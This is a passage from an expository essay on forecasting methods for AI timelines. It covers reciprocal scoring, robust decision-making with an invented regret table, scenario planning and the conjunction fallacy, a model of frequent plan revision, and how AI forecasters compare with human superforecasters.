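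But this was an easier test than a long-range question would be. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, points out that participants were predicting a more skilled group. This gave them a stronger reason to look for the truth than predicting people like themselves would have. The superforecasters were also competing for accuracy on questions whose answers would be known a few weeks later, an outside check that a question about 2100 would lack.

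In a second study, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The teams gave fairly similar answers, and Karger and colleagues argue that the teams' recommendations stand up well in hindsight. The review treats the study only as a demonstration of how to use the method, because nobody can observe what would have happened under policies the country didn't adopt.

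People have also learned to cheat at related games. In one experiment described in the review, online workers earned money according to how their reports matched other people's. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, and were less truthful than a group on fixed pay. However, the game was unusually easy to exploit, and telling the truth took no effort, which favoured fixed pay. In another experiment, researchers tried to apply such scoring to long-term forecasting, but every group was less accurate on average than random guessing.

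The main objection to reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for agreeing with each other, is that they may all share the same mistake. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 gave AI a 20% chance of reaching gold-medal level in mathematics by July 2025, but expected the other superforecasters to say 2%. Reporting 20% would have reduced her prize. AI did reach that level, so her Brier score would have been 0.64 and theirs 0.96, where lower is better. The method would have encouraged her to hide the better forecast. Such disagreements are especially valuable when a trend is about to change.

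Agreement is therefore better evidence of effort than of accuracy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the method could save many lives even if it improves forecasts only over the next one to five years. That is a reasonable hope, but such an improvement would not make a forecast for 2070 reliable.

### Choosing plans that work in many futures

Planners can also look for actions that do acceptably well whichever forecast is right. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a method for this called robust decision-making. Planners use a computer model to simulate how a proposed plan would do in hundreds or thousands of futures. They then look for conditions that the bad outcomes have in common, change the plan to deal with them, and simulate it again.

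One way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much more a plan costs in a given future than the best plan for that future. Suppose a government is preparing for AI that can do most office work, and the three growth laws above describe when it might arrive. The costs in this table are invented.

| Plan | Cost if AI arrives in 6.4 years | In 10 years | In 28.6 years | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
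| Prepare fully now | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $45 billion |
| Wait | $120 billion | $60 billion | $5 billion | $70 billion |
| Start small and expand if AI improves quickly | $60 billion | $45 billion | $20 billion | $15 billion |

The third plan is the best choice in only one of the three futures, but it is never far from the best. It has the lowest average cost under both sets of weights, at $42 billion with weights of 30%, 40% and 30%, and $47.5 billion with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. Moving the central date from 10 years to 6.4 therefore doesn't change the decision. For someone who puts 70% on the late arrival and 10% on the early one, waiting is cheaper, but by only $1.5 billion on average.

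In a 2010 study, Lempert and his colleague David Groves applied robust decision-making to the long-term plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency east of Los Angeles. The plan could become very expensive under climate change. In the simulations, the danger came from a combination of much less rain, larger cuts than expected in imported water, and less rain soaking into the ground. The plan was less vulnerable when the agency could adapt it over time, and expanding groundwater storage and water recycling sooner helped further.

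The agency could use this method because engineers understand how rain, storage and demand affect water supplies. Nobody has a model of similar quality for how a law or a safety measure would affect advanced AI. The result also depends on which futures the planners include. If they add enough extreme ones, every plan fails in at least one future, and the planners still have to decide how likely those futures are.

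Writing a few scenarios is an easier alternative to running thousands of simulations. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to deal with, especially ones nobody has prepared for. Defence planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Plans for difficult cases often help in easier ones too, so Sarma and colleagues warn against preparing only for futures that seem comfortable or probable.

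A vivid scenario can make people overestimate its probability. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and US-Soviet relations would be suspended. The second group gave higher probabilities on average, although two events together can't be more likely than either one alone.

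Detailed AI scenarios carry the same risk. If a story contains ten independent details that each have an 80% chance of being right, the whole story has only about an 11% chance of being entirely right. It may still feel more believable than a vague statement because each detail explains the next. Writers can reduce this problem by giving several scenarios that lead to different outcomes and stating a probability for each. Even a scenario with a 5% probability can be useful if readers use it only to test a plan and remember that it is unlikely.

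### Revising often

People can often do without long-range forecasts if they can keep changing course. Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, studied when this works. In their model, a person makes a choice in every period, and the best choice changes with conditions. Her loss in each period is

½ × (distance from the best choice)² + ½ × α × (change since last period)²

where α measures how expensive it is to change. Costs rise with the square, so one sudden change of 10 units costs ten times as much as ten changes of one unit. This gives her a reason to look ahead and adjust gradually.

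In each period she receives new forecasts for all later periods, so she can correct a poor forecast about a distant period as it approaches. Her best choice is a weighted average of her previous choice and her forecasts, with less weight on later periods. When α is 3, which Millner and Heyen consider fairly high, each period gets about 55% as much weight as the one before. Her forecast for ten periods ahead gets only about 0.2% of the weight of her forecast for the current period.

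Millner and Heyen then asked how the decision-maker in their model would divide a fixed amount of accuracy among forecasts at different ranges. She would put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into anything beyond ten. This held even when changing course was very expensive and the distant future was much more uncertain than the near future. When they ignored that later forecasts can correct earlier ones, long-range forecasts often seemed more valuable.

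A period is the time between forecast updates, so the result isn't a fixed number of years. With yearly updates, the most useful forecasts would look one to four years ahead. This is encouraging for AI, where forecasts over a year or two have been much more useful than predicted dates for human-level AI.

The result applies to some decisions better than others. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (American Economic Association, 2021) gives the example of a farmer who has to choose a crop at the start of the season and can't change it a few months later. Accurate forecasts for next week won't help her choose. Similarly, planning a power station that takes eight years to build requires some view of demand at least eight years ahead.

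Irreversible steps are harder still, because a better forecast the following year can't undo them. The model assumes that every mistake can be corrected with a finite loss, and that equal mistakes in opposite directions are equally bad. Neither assumption holds for extinction, or for a political system that uses AI to lock in its values for millions of years.

Short-range forecasts can still help before an irreversible step, if people can delay it. Suppose the step has an 80% chance of gaining 20 units and a 20% chance of losing 60. Taking it now is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4 units on average. If waiting a year reduces the gain by 2 but lets people learn which outcome to expect, they can skip the step if it would cause a loss, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 18 = 14.4 units on average. The advantage disappears if a rival will take the step anyway, or if people learn nothing during the year.

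Millner and Heyen also assume the person can't affect the conditions she is trying to predict. They think their model suits a town adapting to climate change better than the world deciding how much to cut emissions. For AI, a school or pension fund is in the town's position, while a major government or a leading AI company can change the pace of progress. Such governments and companies also need conditional forecasts, which predict what their actions would cause.

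Frequent revision is useful only if organisations also respond quickly enough. If AI ability doubles every four months, an organisation that takes a year to act will face systems eight times as capable as the ones it set out to address. Sarma and colleagues think annual reviews would be too slow if AI starts to transform society in the late 2020s. They recommend deciding in advance which events should prompt a new plan, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

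The right trigger depends on the decision. In their view, security measures should respond to new capabilities, such as a change in the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity. Policies for workers can wait for evidence from the job market, while investment in innovation should continue whatever the timeline. A trigger written down beforehand is also harder to explain away later, when people may have become used to rapid change or have money at stake.

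### What AI forecasters add

AI systems could make most of these methods cheaper because they are now close to skilled people at short-range forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* compares them on a rough scale, loosely based on Metaculus results and some of the author's own estimates.

| Forecaster | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Always saying 50% | −20 |
| Average person | 0 |
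| Best AI model without special tools | 20 |
| Combined forecast of a crowd | 25 |
| Best specialised AI system | 30 |
| Professional superforecasters | 35 |
| Best human team in ideal conditions | 40–50 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 |

The best AI system is slightly behind professional superforecasters but ahead of a crowd. The author is about 70% confident that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters. He compares this with past improvements in forecasting and gets possible limits of 56 and 65 on the same scale.

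Daniel Reeves argues for a lower limit on how much forecasters can predict. He helped show in 2010 that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for box-office takings. Perhaps the models already captured most of what was predictable about these events. But according to Astral Codex Ten, leagues deliberately make sport hard to predict by keeping teams evenly matched. On the mostly geopolitical questions at Metaculus, professional forecasters improve on 50% guesses by 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for the markets in the sports study.

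The post suggests that whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 may be much more predictable than a football match, at least for someone who fully understood AI and economics. That seems too optimistic, because the answer also depends on future discoveries and laws, and a better understanding of today's AI wouldn't reveal all of them.

For now, AI's main advantage in forecasting is that it can do a lot of work quickly. The conditional-trees study needed more than 20 interviews and 75 carefully written questions, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could do part of this work. Researchers have since used them to write thousands of forecasting questions and automatically reject most of them. An AI forecaster could also answer the question at every branch of a large tree, check that the probabilities are consistent, and update them all whenever new evidence arrives.

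A thousand copies of one AI model would tend to share the same errors, so taking the median of their forecasts would help less than it does with people. Reciprocal scoring would work especially badly, because the copies could agree almost perfectly while all being wrong.

It is also hard to test whether AI can forecast decades ahead. Recent training text includes what happened, so asking a model trained on it to "predict" 2026 from the viewpoint of 2006 proves little. A fair test would need a model trained only on text written before 2006, and much less such text exists. Even then, the test would cover only one twenty-year period, and many of the answers would depend on the same few events.
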